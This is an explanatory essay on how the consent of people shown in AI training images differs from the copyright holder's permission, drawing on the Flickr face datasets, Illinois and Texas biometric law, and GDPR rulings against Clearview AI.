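# Consent of People Depicted in AI Training Data, as Distinct from Copyright Permission

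## What the copyright holder controls and what the depicted person controls

Companies and researchers train AI systems on photographs, videos and voice recordings of real people, many of them collected from public web pages. Two parties can have a claim over a single file. The copyright holder owns the exclusive right to copy the work and is usually the photographer, the producer or a company that bought the right. The depicted person is anyone recognisable in the file by face, body or voice, and often owns nothing in it. A developer can have permission from one but not the other. Most of the public argument has been about copyright, and *Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh) noted in 2023 that the consent of the people in the pictures gets less attention.

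### A photograph from a wedding

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a guest at a wedding and puts it on a photo-sharing site under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone reuse the picture as long as they credit her. A scraper (a program that automatically collects files from web pages) later picks it up along with millions of others, and it ends up in a dataset for training image models without anyone having asked the guest at any point.

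The photographer owned the copyright from the moment she pressed the shutter. *Copyrighting People* (Rothman, 2024) traces an argument from the 1800s over whether the sitter should own it instead, which photographers have mostly won. One photographer sued the model Emily Ratajkowski for posting on Instagram a picture he had taken of her in the street without her permission, and the court let his claim go ahead. The wedding guest is safer because the licence lets her repost the picture with credit. Whether she could have objected to being photographed depends on the country. Some countries require consent even for taking a photograph, according to Wikimedia Commons' *Photographs of identifiable people*.

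Posting the picture under the licence gives away some of the photographer's rights and none of the guest's. Creative Commons, the non-profit that writes these licences, says they do not cover the publicity, personality or privacy rights of third parties, and that the licensor does not promise to have a model release (a signed agreement from the person in the picture). The photographer does waive her own rights of this kind, as far as reuse requires. If she is visible in a mirror behind the guest, reusers have her agreement to appear but not the guest's. She cannot later revoke the licence for anyone who keeps to its terms.

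The photographer can demand little when the scraper copies the picture. Her credit condition applies only when somebody shares the picture publicly, as a Creative Commons primer explains, and no condition of the licence applies where a copyright exception already allows the copying. She would be better placed if she had reserved all her rights. Creative Commons' *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (2026) describes the European Union's exception for text and data mining, which includes AI training. Outside scientific research, a copyright holder can opt out of this exception with a machine-readable notice. In the United States she could sue, and a court would decide whether the training was fair use, a defence judged case by case.

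The guest signed nothing, so none of this limits her. If the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies, she can ask whoever holds the picture for access to it, request its deletion and object to its use, even though it was on a public page. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with California and Oregon, whose privacy laws exempt "publicly available" information. Both exemptions depend partly on whether the person made the information public herself. The guest did not, so the exemptions are harder to apply to her, though not clearly inapplicable. In practice, her more basic problem is that she doesn't know the dataset exists.

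If somebody uses the trained model to make a picture of the guest at a party she never attended, the photographer has a claim only if the picture is too similar to her own photograph, but the guest may have one simply because the picture shows her face.

People depicted in photographs have sometimes won in court as copyright owners when their privacy and publicity claims failed. In *Monge v. Maya Magazines*, a celebrity couple sued a gossip magazine that had printed photographs of their wedding. The trial court dismissed their privacy and publicity claims, but they won on appeal because they also held the copyright. Catherine Balsley, a newscaster photographed at a wet T-shirt contest, bought the copyright from the photographer and won a copyright claim against *Hustler* magazine after her privacy and publicity claims had failed. Rothman reads such cases as evidence that copyright can protect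 a depicted person's privacy, but only if that person owns the copyright.

### From web page to model

The wedding example leaves out most of the people who handle the picture on its way into a model. Hong and colleagues list the roles in *The Subjects and Stages of AI Dataset Development*, extending a scheme from Khan and Hanna (2022). The roles on the web are the data subject (the guest), the data owner (the photographer), the uploader, and the site host, who sets the site's terms of use. The uploader may be someone else, such as a wedding venue that posts the photographer's picture on its own page as an advertisement. The dataset curator then assembles the collection, and the model developer downloads it and trains on it. One person can fill several of these roles.

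The curators of CommonPool, the dataset that Hong and colleagues audited, started from web snapshots that the non-profit Common Crawl had made between 2014 and 2022. They extracted the address of each image and its alt text, the description that a page's author attaches for people who cannot see the image, and used that text as a caption. After downloading the images, filtering them and removing duplicates, they published a table of 12.8 billion addresses and captions, without the images. Anyone who wants to train on CommonPool runs a script that downloads every image again from its address.

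This design makes it hard to say who is responsible. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of the same kind, and wanted them removed, one of its makers replied that the hosting website was responsible, since the curators "are not hosting any of these images". That is accurate, but if the host takes a picture down, the copies that developers have already downloaded remain.

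The photographer and the host also have ways of refusing that the guest lacks. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, looked for signs of refusal in CommonPool: copyright notices in captions and file metadata, watermarks, terms of service, and robots.txt, a file in which a site lists the crawlers it allows. A photographer can add a watermark, and a host can edit robots.txt. The guest is also not among the parties that Lee and colleagues define, who are the curator, the dataset user, the data owner and the data host. That is reasonable for an audit mainly concerned with copyright, but a curator who honoured every one of those signals would still not have asked for her consent.

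### Copying, identifying, imitating

The phrase "using someone's photo for AI" can refer to at least three different acts, and a right over one may give no control over the others.

The script copies the image file by requesting it from its address and saving it. The training program then reads the file. None of this requires anyone to know who the guest is.

Identifying the guest means working out who she is, or making that possible. Face recognition software finds the face in the picture, crops it and runs it through a neural network that outputs a list of numbers called a face template. Developers train the network so that pictures of the same person give more similar templates than pictures of different people. To find the guest in other photographs, the software compares her template with templates from those photographs and picks out the closest. Once the operator has her template,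 it could delete the wedding picture and still recognise her.

Imitating a real person means making a digital replica, a realistic new image or recording of them. The wedding picture need not have been in the training set, because someone can give an existing image generator a few photographs of the guest and ask for more. Sometimes, though, imitation and copying overlap. Hong and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers typed captions from the training data into image generators and got back pictures almost identical to the originals. This is called memorisation, which occurs when a trained model retains particular examples closely enough to reproduce them.

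*Discit ergo est*, by Mahari and Longpre, describes three stages of possible copyright infringement: scraping works into a dataset, training on them, and generating output. Identifying the people depicted is not among them, and there is little reason to include it, since matching a face does not compete with anyone's photograph.

### Who holds which right

Copyright protects original expression fixed in a tangible form, such as a photograph or a recording. The author usually holds it first and can sell it. A licence permits something copyright would otherwise forbid, while the holder keeps ownership. Copyright restricts copying but does not protect facts, so a photographer has no evident claim over measurements taken of a face in a lawful copy of her picture. Copyright restricts imitation only partly. American courts treat a person's name, voice and likeness as outside copyright, and the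 federal statute lets anyone make a new recording that merely sounds like an old one. Rothman thinks this boundary is under strain. Record companies suing AI music firms argue that songs infringe their recordings partly because the voices are recognisable.

**Personal data** is the GDPR's term for "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", whom it calls the data subject. She keeps her rights over that data no matter who owns or buys the photograph. Her rights cover copying, because storing a recognisable picture counts as processing personal data. The GDPR is stricter about identifying her, and generally prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone without a special justification such as explicit consent. Her rights also cover an imitation if it relates to an identifiable person, though the GDPR's drafters did not write it with replicas in mind.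 *Building Legal Datasets* (2021) stresses that where consent is the legal basis, the person can withdraw it at any time, unlike an irrevocable licence from the photographer.

In many civil-law countries, a **personality right** is a person's right to control the use of their name, image and voice as part of their dignity. The depicted person can usually let others use their image but cannot sell the right outright. The right is strongest against publishing or exploiting a likeness, which can include an imitation, and less certain against copying an image into a dataset that the public never sees. The law varies considerably between countries. According to New Zealand government guidance on data.govt.nz, someone in a photograph may have privacy rights, a right to be shown in a particular manner or contractual rights against the photographer, depending on the law that applies.

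**The right of publicity** is the nearest American equivalent. It exists under state law and lets people stop others from exploiting their name, likeness or voice. In many states it is fully transferable property, so a person can permanently lose the rights to their own name and voice, according to a critical post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The right covers exploitation, including imitation, but does not easily reach a face template that a company keeps to itself. Its scope also varies by state. California's statute concerns advertising and selling, while Indiana and Pennsylvania require the identity to have commercial value, so an unknown wedding guest may have no claim there.

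Some laws deal with only one of the three acts. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) notes that Illinois requires companies to notify people and get their written consent before collecting their biometric data, which is a rule about identifying. The NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Congress, is about imitating. It would give every individual a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance, and make people and companies liable for producing or distributing unauthorised ones, according to Donaldson (2026) in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. Licences would have to be in writing, describe the intended uses and last no more than ten years during the person's life, according to the Free Speech Coalition's summary, *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*. A developer who copied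 the guest's picture and trained a model that never depicted her would not violate such a right.

### Whether a lawful copy is enough

One view is that a developer who has lawfully obtained a public picture needs nobody else's agreement to train on it. Training does make copies, but the model is supposed to keep only general patterns, such as how faces tend to look and which words go with which shapes. Copyright does not protect such patterns, and Creative Commons (2025) says in its short answer that "AI training is often permitted by copyright". If even the photographer cannot object, it seems strange to give a veto to a person in the picture whose face made a minute difference to the result. There is also a good practical argument. A curator with billions of images has a web address and a caption for each, but usually not the names of the people shown. To ask them for permission, the curator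 would first have to identify them, which is more invasive than the copying.

A weakness of this argument is that it mostly concerns copyright, and Creative Commons itself says that other rights may need separate clearance. The claim that models keep only general patterns is also an empirical one, and it is false whenever a model memorises training data. Creative Commons calls memorisation generally uncommon, but that does not help a person whose picture a model reproduces.

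The opposing view is that the depicted person must agree separately. Rothman notes that photographing a vase of flowers is not the same as capturing a living person, and argues that agreeing to appear in one work should not amount to agreeing to appear in others. She accepts exceptions, since photojournalism could not exist if everyone in the frame had a veto, but thinks that in many cases the people who make and use such images can and should ask. Hong and colleagues add an argument about what "public" means, drawing on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, for whom privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits its original setting. The wedding picture was on a public page, but probably only friends of the couple ever looked at it. A scraper removes that obscurity even though it copies nothing secret.

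Public opinion may lean the same way. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners, most of them in Europe, and found that 90% of the public respondents and 64% of the practitioners opposed training on public data without explicit consent. This evidence is indirect because the survey asked about the copyright holder's consent, not the depicted person's. They also recruited through university mailing lists, Reddit and a survey exchange, so the exact percentages may not hold more widely.

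People who want separate consent disagree about what form it should take. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, proposes collecting data only when people opt in, instead of collecting it unless they object. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) would let creators consent separately to training, to a model's use of their work when it generates output, and to distribution of the result. The proposal is for rights holders, but it would also suit the guest, who might accept being one of billions of faces in a training set but strongly object to a replica of herself.

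The most serious doubt about consent comes from privacy scholars who are themselves critical of scraping. Daniel Solove, whom Hong and colleagues cite at length, argues that people already face far more requests than they can sensibly judge, and that they cannot foresee what a company will infer from their data. On that argument, a consent form for every photograph would add another request and give the person depicted little control. Hong and colleagues would prefer that lawmakers narrow what counts as "publicly available", which would put the burden on whoever collects the picture and protect the person depicted even if she never learned that it was in a dataset.

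## Flickr photographs in face recognition datasets and the Illinois lawsuits

Between 2015 and 2019, researchers at the University of Washington and at IBM each built a large collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing site. They relied on the Creative Commons licences that the photographers had chosen and did not ask the people in the pictures for permission. Some of those people lived in Illinois, where a 2008 law requires companies to get written consent before scanning anyone's face, and residents sued under that law.

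### From photo albums to face measurements

Both teams started from a list of links to about 100 million Flickr photos and videos under Creative Commons licences, which Yahoo, then Flickr's owner, published in June 2014. Yahoo's researchers wanted universities to have something like the private collections of Google and Facebook. Yahoo did not tell the users. It released links without the images so that a photo would drop out if its owner deleted it or made it private. The New York Times found in 2019 that this safeguard did not always work, because some researchers had downloaded the photos and were sharing copies, and a flaw in Flickr kept some private photos reachable. The article is also available as *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology* from IGPA, a policy institute at the University of Illinois.

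Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues (2015) describe the Washington dataset, MegaFace, in *The MegaFace Benchmark*. They built it to test whether software could pick one person out of a million. Public datasets mostly held celebrities, who are too few for such a test. So they went through Yahoo's list account by account, taking one photo with a large enough face from each user, then a second from each, until they had 1,027,060 photos of about 690,000 people. For every face they estimated 49 landmark points and the angle of the head. In the test, a program received a photo of a known person and had to find another photo of that person among the Flickr faces, which the researchers called distractors. Programs that scored above 95% on the older standard test found the right face only 35% to 75% of the time.

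Two years later, Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman (2017), in *Level Playing Field for Million Scale Face Recognition*, turned the project into a training set. Training needs several photos of each person, with a label showing which ones belong together, and Flickr photos come without names. They produced the labels with face recognition itself:

1. They ran a face detector over Yahoo's whole list and kept 40 million faces from 130,154 accounts.
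2. A neural network computed a face template of 1,024 numbers for each face.
3. Within each account, a program measured how far apart the templates were and linked faces that were close relative to the account's average. It never linked two faces from the same photo.
4. A group of at least three linked faces counted as one person.

After removing doubtful groups, the researchers had 4,753,320 faces of 672,057 people. On test photos where the right answer was known, about 98% of the faces in a group belonged there. The grouping did not require anyone's name, but it went well beyond copying pictures, because the researchers computed templates of strangers' faces and used them to decide which pictures showed the same person.

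IBM built its Diversity in Faces dataset to measure how faces vary. In *Diversity in Faces*, Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) pointed out that most face datasets were heavily skewed, with lighter-skinned people making up more than 80% of the faces in six of the eight they compared, and that systems trained on them made more mistakes on everyone else. They checked each link on Yahoo's list, downloaded only photos with a Creative Commons licence, and kept about 970,000 clear, roughly frontal faces. Software located 68 points on each face and used them to calculate measurements such as the height of the upper lip, the width of the nose and the ratio of the face's height to its width. Other programs scored symmetry, skin colour and the contrast between the lips and the surrounding skin, and predicted age and gender. IBM did not label which photos showed the same person.

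When NBC News reported on the dataset in March 2019, IBM defended it as research into accuracy with no commercial use, according to Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019). I think that fairly answers a complaint about motive, but it does not address the complaint that the people shown had not consented.

### Who used them, and how they were withdrawn

The University of Washington asked people who downloaded MegaFace to use it only for non-commercial research and education. More than 100 groups registered for the first competition, and Google and the Russian company NtechLab were among those that submitted results. According to a New York Times report reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2021), the dataset was downloaded more than 6,000 times by companies and government agencies, including the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, the CIA's investment arm and TikTok's parent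 company ByteDance. The artist and researcher Adam Harvey, who audits face datasets, also found download requests from Europol and the Turkish police. Harvey (2021), in *MegaFace*, lists another from the chief executive of Clearview AI, a face search company that later settled Illinois lawsuits against it.

Outsiders know that NtechLab and SenseTime downloaded MegaFace, but they can't check the companies' accounts of how they used it. NtechLab said it deleted the dataset after the competition and never trained its main algorithm on it. SenseTime, a Chinese company whose technology the police have used to monitor Uighurs, said its researchers used the data only for academic work.

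The university stopped distributing MegaFace in June 2020, saying that the competition was over and the platform was too much work to maintain. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, report that IBM's dataset had also been deleted, and attribute both deletions to the investigations. IBM had earlier offered to remove photos on request, but the offer was hard to use because IBM sent the dataset only to research teams and people could not find out whether they were in it. Dan Robitzki, citing NBC, reported in Futurism that a photographer with more than 1,000 photos in the dataset got four of them deleted.

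Withdrawal also did not affect copies that had already been downloaded. By 2019 other researchers had built at least three more datasets from MegaFace, for studying age, low-resolution images and bias.

### What the licences settled

MegaFace had copyright problems apart from any question of consent. Its makers had wanted photos "free of licensing restrictions", but Harvey checked the licences of all 3,311,471 photos in the training set and found that 69% barred commercial use and all required credit. The download did not credit the photographers, but it included an address or number linking to each photo on Flickr, which a university spokesman described as a way of honouring the licences. Reporters then used those numbers to trace the photographers and, through them, the children in the pictures.

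All of these breaches concern the photographer rather than the people depicted, who often appeared in photos a relative had posted. J., a 15-year-old in Las Vegas, was in MegaFace because his uncle had put photos of a family reunion on Flickr a decade earlier. Chris Scheufele, a web developer in Illinois, told the Times that anyone who uploads something should expect others to scrape it. When the reporter asked about the people in his photos, he laughed and said he hadn't talked to his wife about it.

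Creative Commons responded to the IBM story within a day with *Use and Fair Use*, which explained that its licences only loosen copyright and that fair use can allow AI training without any licence. It said that "copyright is not a good tool to protect individual privacy" and left that problem to public policy. Choosing a stricter licence would not have helped much either. Nick Alt, a Los Angeles entrepreneur, had joined Flickr because he could mark his photos non-commercial, but they ended up in MegaFace anyway. Creative Commons now advises that a restrictive licence is not an effective way to block AI training. It is developing CC Signals, a set of options for stating when and how AI developers may use a work, but these too are for the person who shares the work, not the people depicted in it.

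Prabhu and Birhane argue that dataset builders treat a Creative Commons licence as a sign that everyone involved has consented, an assumption they call "the Creative Commons fallacy". They are right that the licence does not show this, as Creative Commons itself agrees. But lack of consent does not by itself make the datasets unlawful. It matters legally only where some other law requires consent, and most of the United States had no such law.

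Their main example is a dispute from 2007. Justin Wong, a church counsellor in Texas, took a photo of Alison Chang, a minor, and posted it on Flickr under the Creative Commons Attribution licence. Virgin Mobile Australia put it on bus shelters with the slogan "Dump your pen friend". Chang found out when a friend emailed her a picture of the advertisement. Her mother and Wong sued in Texas. Wong could complain that the company had not given him the credit the licence required. Chang was not a party to the licence, and her claims were for invasion of privacy and libel.

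The family also sued Creative Commons, claiming that it had failed to warn users that its licences do not cover privacy and publicity rights, but dropped that claim two months later. The dispute illustrates the gap between copyright permission and the consent of the person depicted, but no court decided whether Virgin needed Chang's consent. In *Chang v. Virgin Mobile USA, LLC* (2009), the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas dismissed the case because the company had used the photo only in Australia and had too little connection with Texas. Claims by other depicted people later failed because of geography too.

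### The Illinois law

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, after the bankruptcy of Pay by Touch, a company that held many people's fingerprints and could have sold them. Nobody from the technology industry commented on the bill.

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act defines a biometric identifier as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. The definition excludes photographs. The Act also protects "biometric information", which is information based on an identifier and used to identify someone. The Act therefore does not restrict a company from keeping a person's photograph, but the company may need that person's consent to run software that measures their face.

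Before collecting an identifier, a private company must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why, and for how long. It must then get a written release (informed written consent), which since 2024 can be signed electronically. The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data and may not sell it. These requirements apply whether or not the photographer gave permission. Government bodies are exempt, and the University of Washington, a public university, relied on that exemption when reporters asked about MegaFace.

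The Act is unusual because it lets the person scanned sue. A court can award $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, or the actual loss if that is higher. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a person can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. The Times estimated that MegaFace contained between 6,000 and 13,000 people from Illinois. At $5,000 per person, a company that scanned 13,000 people once each could owe $65 million, and dozens of companies had probably processed the faces.

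The total damages depend heavily on what counts as one violation. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), about a restaurant chain that scanned its workers' fingerprints, the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a new violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The legislature changed the rule in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation, for which the person can recover once. Damages over training data therefore depend mostly on the number of people in the dataset, not on how many times a company scans each face. Federal judges in Illinois at first disagreed about whether the change applied to suits already under way.

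### Vance v. IBM and the suits that followed

Tim Janecyk and Steven Vance, two Illinois residents who had posted photos on Flickr, sued IBM in January 2020 over its Diversity in Faces dataset. IBM argued that the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act excludes photographs and therefore also measurements taken from them, and that nothing relevant had happened in Illinois. In September 2020 a federal judge in Chicago let the central claims go ahead. He did not accept that a face scan loses protection because it was made from a photograph, and he thought it too early to decide where the events had taken place. His order did not decide whether IBM had broken the law. Harvey (2021), in *IBM Diversity in Faces*, listed the suit as still active.

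In July 2020 Vance and Janecyk also sued companies that had obtained the dataset from IBM, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Microsoft and Amazon won their cases in October 2022. Illinois statutes apply only within the state unless the legislature clearly provides otherwise, so the plaintiffs had to show that the important events took place mainly in Illinois. According to the evidence, a Microsoft contractor in Washington State and an intern in New York had each downloaded the dataset, decided it was unsuitable for their projects and did not use it. The judge in Seattle held that Microsoft's conduct had too little connection to Illinois, and ruled for Amazon on the same ground.

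Matthew Kugler, a law professor at Northwestern University, told the Times in 2019 that nobody knew what would happen if a company took photos uploaded in Illinois and processed them elsewhere. These judgments are one answer, which is discouraging for depicted people because the company chooses where to process the photos. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, was less strict in *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), a case about software that recognised users' faces in uploaded photos. It thought the legislature had probably meant to protect people in Illinois even when some of the processing happened outside the state. Facebook later settled the case for $650 million.

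### People who never joined

The *Patel* settlement covered Facebook users. Clayton Zellmer had never had an account, but his friends had uploaded photos of him, and he sued, alleging that Facebook had scanned his face without his consent. His position resembles the wedding guest's, except that Facebook was running face recognition on the photos.

Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature computed a "face signature" for each face in an uploaded photo, compared it with stored templates of the uploader's friends who had the feature switched on, and suggested a name if it found a match. Facebook had no template for Zellmer because it made templates only for users.

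The trial judge ruled for Facebook, reasoning that the legislature could not have expected a company to get consent from strangers. In *Zellmer v. Facebook* (2024), the Ninth Circuit rejected that reasoning and held that Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act protects anyone whose biometric data a company collects, whether or not they are a customer. Zellmer still lost, because the court read "identifier" to mean something that can identify a person. Facebook's evidence was that it did not keep face signatures, that nobody could reconstruct a face from one, and that it had no data on Zellmer to match his signature against.

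A person in a friend's photo therefore has the same right as a user, but that right gives little protection if the company computes numbers from the face and then discards them. MegaFace looks worse under this test than Tag Suggestions because its makers used templates to sort photos of strangers by person. Diversity in Faces is harder to judge because IBM recorded dozens of measurements of each face but did not try to match them to anyone. *Zellmer* leaves fairly open whether measurements count under the law if they could identify a person but nobody has used them that way. The decision binds only federal courts in the western states, and Illinois judges may read their state's law differently.

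### The smart glasses suits

Those Illinois judges now have a case about Meta, Facebook's parent company, and NameTag, its face recognition software for smart glasses. In April 2026 more than 70 advocacy groups demanded that Meta scrap NameTag, warning that stalkers could use it to identify strangers, according to EPIC's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* (2026). Wired then reported that Meta had already put the code on millions of phones, inside the app that runs the glasses, but had not switched the feature on. Once active, it would turn each face the camera captures into a template and compare it with a set of templates that is stored on the wearer's phone and that Meta could update.

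In September 2026 Francisco Alvarez of Illinois and Jeremy Wahl of California sued Meta with their children in federal court in Illinois. They say Meta developed NameTag with photos from Facebook and Instagram, including photos of people who use neither (Sumsub 2026). They also claim that Meta trained its image generators Emu and Muse Image on such photos, and that this training created and stored biometric information about the people in them, according to a law firm's release in Orange Leader. They seek the full $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. Meta told Wired that the suit was "without merit" and that it had been open about how it uses people's information, according to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*. Dozens of consumers are suing separately over video recorded by Meta's AI glasses, and Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander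 Class* reports that they have added claims for bystanders who never agreed to be filmed.

The claim about image generators seems weaker to me than the one about NameTag, because face recognition can't work without templates. An image generator can learn from a photo without computing anything designed to tell one person from another, so the plaintiffs would have to show that Meta's training did compute something of that kind.

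Meta has asked an Illinois federal judge to dismiss a proposed class action over facial data and AI training. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* reports two of its arguments. One is that the plaintiffs cannot show that Meta used their specific photos. The other relies on an exemption in the Illinois Act for financial institutions subject to federal privacy rules and for their affiliates, because Meta has a financial services subsidiary. Judges have already applied the exemption to universities that handle student loans, which makes Meta's argument more plausible, but accepting it would exempt a very large company from the Act because of a small part of its business.

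The argument about specific photos matters more for everybody else, because almost no depicted person could identify the photos at the start of a case. The principle behind it is sound, since people can sue only over their own faces. But Meta holds the only records of what it trained on, and a plaintiff normally sees a defendant's records only after the judge has refused to dismiss the suit. Plaintiffs are supposed to need only a plausible claim to avoid dismissal. If the judge requires more, the case ends before they can see the records.

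Unlike private training sets, the Flickr datasets were available to outsiders. Harvey built a search tool that lets people check whether their photos are in MegaFace or Diversity in Faces, and his *Creative Commons Biometrics* recounts that the filmmaker Brett Gaylor found his honeymoon pictures in both. The tool works best for photographers because it searches by Flickr username, photo address or hashtag, so J. would have had to know about his uncle's album. People can't search a private training set, so a strict burden of proof would leave a company that publishes its dataset more exposed to lawsuits than one that keeps it secret. Company records can also help the defense, and Microsoft won partly because its records showed how little it had done.

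### Texas since January 2026

Texas has had a biometric law since 2009. It covers the same kinds of identifier as the Illinois law and requires a company to inform people and get their consent before capturing one for a commercial purpose, though neither has to be in writing. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. In 2022 he sued Meta on behalf of millions of Texans, including people who had never used Facebook (Michigan Public, *Texas sues Meta, saying it misused facial recognition data*, 2022). Meta settled for $1.4 billion. Because the state brings these cases, no depicted person has to prove that a particular photo was used.

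Under a Texas amendment in force since 1 January 2026, a company can no longer claim that someone was informed and consented merely because an image of them is on the internet, unless that person made it public. The rule separates the consent of the person depicted from the permission of the photographer or uploader, a distinction ignored in compiling the Flickr datasets. J.'s uncle could not have consented for him under this rule, and the wedding photographer could not have consented for her guest.

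The same amendment removes much of this protection by exempting the development and training of AI models, including the related processing and storage of biometric identifiers, unless a system is used or deployed for the purpose of "uniquely identifying a specific individual". An image generator such as Emu would normally be exempt, but NameTag probably would not be once Meta switched it on. It is less clear whether the exemption covers NameTag while its code sits unused on people's phones, or a research dataset like MegaFace, whose makers compute templates but leave identification to others. If a company collects identifiers for training and later uses them for a commercial purpose outside the exemption, the law's rules on keeping and destroying them apply, along with its penalties.

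Illinois has no such exemption for training. A company there needs the written release before it collects the scan, whatever it plans to build.

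## Clearview AI and European biometric data law

European law also treats a photograph differently from the face template computed from it. The main rules are in the GDPR, which applies in every EU country and, in a nearly identical version, in the United Kingdom. Regulators have applied them to Clearview AI, a New York company that copies photographs of faces from public web pages and sells police the ability to search them. Clearview doesn't ask the people in the photographs or the photographers for permission.

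### How a search works

Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded Clearview in 2017. Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) summarises what the Dutch data protection authority found out about the product:

1. Clearview copies photographs from social media, news sites, mugshot pages and American databases of convicted people, and keeps the information attached to each one.
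2. A neural network computes a face template for each face.
3. A customer uploads a photograph of an unknown person, and the software returns the stored photographs whose templates match.

Each result links to the page where Clearview found it. Writing for the federal appeals court in Chicago, Hamilton (2026) noted in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* that these pages can reveal a person's relationships, politics and religion as well as their identity. If a security camera filmed the wedding guest, an officer searching for her face might land on the photographer's page and learn whose wedding she went to. The match could also be wrong, because the software only estimates how likely two pictures are to show the same person.

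The database held about three billion images in early 2020 and ten billion by October 2021. By October 2025 Clearview claimed more than 60 billion, according to noyb, a privacy group in Vienna. One person may appear in hundreds of these images. Clearview's early customers included shops, banks and police forces, but it now sells only to American federal and state agencies and their contractors.

### When a photograph becomes biometric data

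Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and that allow or confirm the person's unique identification. It gives facial images as an example, but under Recital 51, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the regulation, a photograph counts as biometric data only when someone processes it by a technical means that allows unique identification or authentication. A wedding picture on a photographer's page is personal data, and the biometric rules become relevant when Clearview's network computes a template from it.

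In January 2021, the Hamburg data protection authority ordered Clearview to delete the biometric template of Matthias Marx, a local man who had complained, but not the photographs of him. This was one of the first European decisions about the company.

Article 9(1) prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person", so whether it applies depends partly on why someone computes a template. The article lists such data among the special categories, along with data on health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Article 9(2) contains ten exceptions. A company needs one of them as well as a legal basis under Article 6, which any use of personal data requires.

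Deleting a template quickly may not help. In draft guidelines for the police, the EDPB, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, took the view that computing a template interferes with a person's rights even if the police delete it as soon as a search finds no match. That view is much stricter than the ruling in *Zellmer*, where Facebook won largely because it did not keep its face signatures. The guidelines concern fundamental rights and police work, so they are not a direct interpretation of Article 9.

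Explicit consent comes closest of the ten exceptions to what people usually mean by permission. The depicted person has to agree expressly, for one or more specified purposes. Neither posing for the photographer nor the photographer's licence is enough. Clearview had no such consent and would have struggled to ask for it, since it did not know who the people in its database were, as the Northern District of Illinois noted in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*.

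### Photographs that somebody else posted

All of Clearview's photographs came from public sources, so its most promising exception was Article 9(2)(e), which covers personal data "manifestly made public by the data subject". The Dutch authority rejected it. Flib's *Dutch DPA fines for GDPR violation*, an article by the lawyer Jop Fellinger, quotes the authority's reasoning that the person must have intended, by a clear and active step, to show the data to a wide audience. A photograph posted by a third party does not qualify, nor does the profile picture of someone who has set their account to private, if the site shows the picture anyway and gives them no way to hide it.

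The wedding photographer and J.'s uncle are both third parties in this sense. Owning the copyright makes no difference under Article 9(2)(e), because only an act by the depicted person counts.

Selfies are a harder case. According to the EDPB's guidelines, someone who publishes a portrait has not also published the biometric template that software could extract from it. The exception would apply only if the person had deliberately published the template itself, which almost nobody does. The Dutch authority repeated this point in its guidance on scraping two weeks before the Clearview decision, and Fellinger criticises it for leaving the point out of the decision. The criticism seems fair, because without that point Clearview could still argue that the exception covers people who posted their own portraits publicly, and a database drawn partly from social media must include many of them.

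The EDPB's reading makes the exception almost useless for biometric data, but the exception also applies to the other special categories, where it makes more sense. For example, a politician who announces her party membership has published the sensitive fact itself.

### Which training sets fall under Article 9

A Clearview search is an easy case because its whole purpose is to identify people. A developer can train a model on a face without trying to identify the person, and Article 9 does not expressly address this.

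Training a face recogniser means repeatedly computing templates of the faces in the training set with a technique meant to tell people apart, which fits Article 4(14) and recital 51 well. The developer's best defence is that Article 9(1) covers biometric data only when it is processed for the purpose of uniquely identifying someone. The developer computes the templates to improve the network, and can discard them without having learned anything about anyone.

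This defence is weakest where face recognition also helped to build the training set, as it did for MegaFace. Its makers attached no names to the faces they grouped, but under the GDPR a person can be identifiable without a name if others can single them out. If MegaFace had fallen under the GDPR, its makers would probably have needed explicit consent or the exception for scientific research, which requires a supporting EU or national law with safeguards.

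The defence is stronger when the labels came from another source, such as volunteers who supplied several pictures of themselves. Even then, each round of training checks whether two faces belong to the same person, so a regulator could reasonably find that the purpose is still identification. Portraits that nobody has run through facial recognition software are not biometric data, but a developer who intends to train a recogniser on them should have an Article 9 exception before starting.

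An image generator is usually trained to remove random noise that has been added to photographs, using their captions as a guide. The network forms an internal description of each picture, including any faces in it, but the training does not reward it for telling one person from another. The developer can argue that nobody has processed the photographs by a means that allows unique identification, so under recital 51 they are still ordinary photographs, and that identification was never the purpose. The EDPB's draft guidelines offer some support by analogy, since the board thinks that software for recognising silhouettes may fall outside the special categories if it does not aim to identify anyone uniquely.

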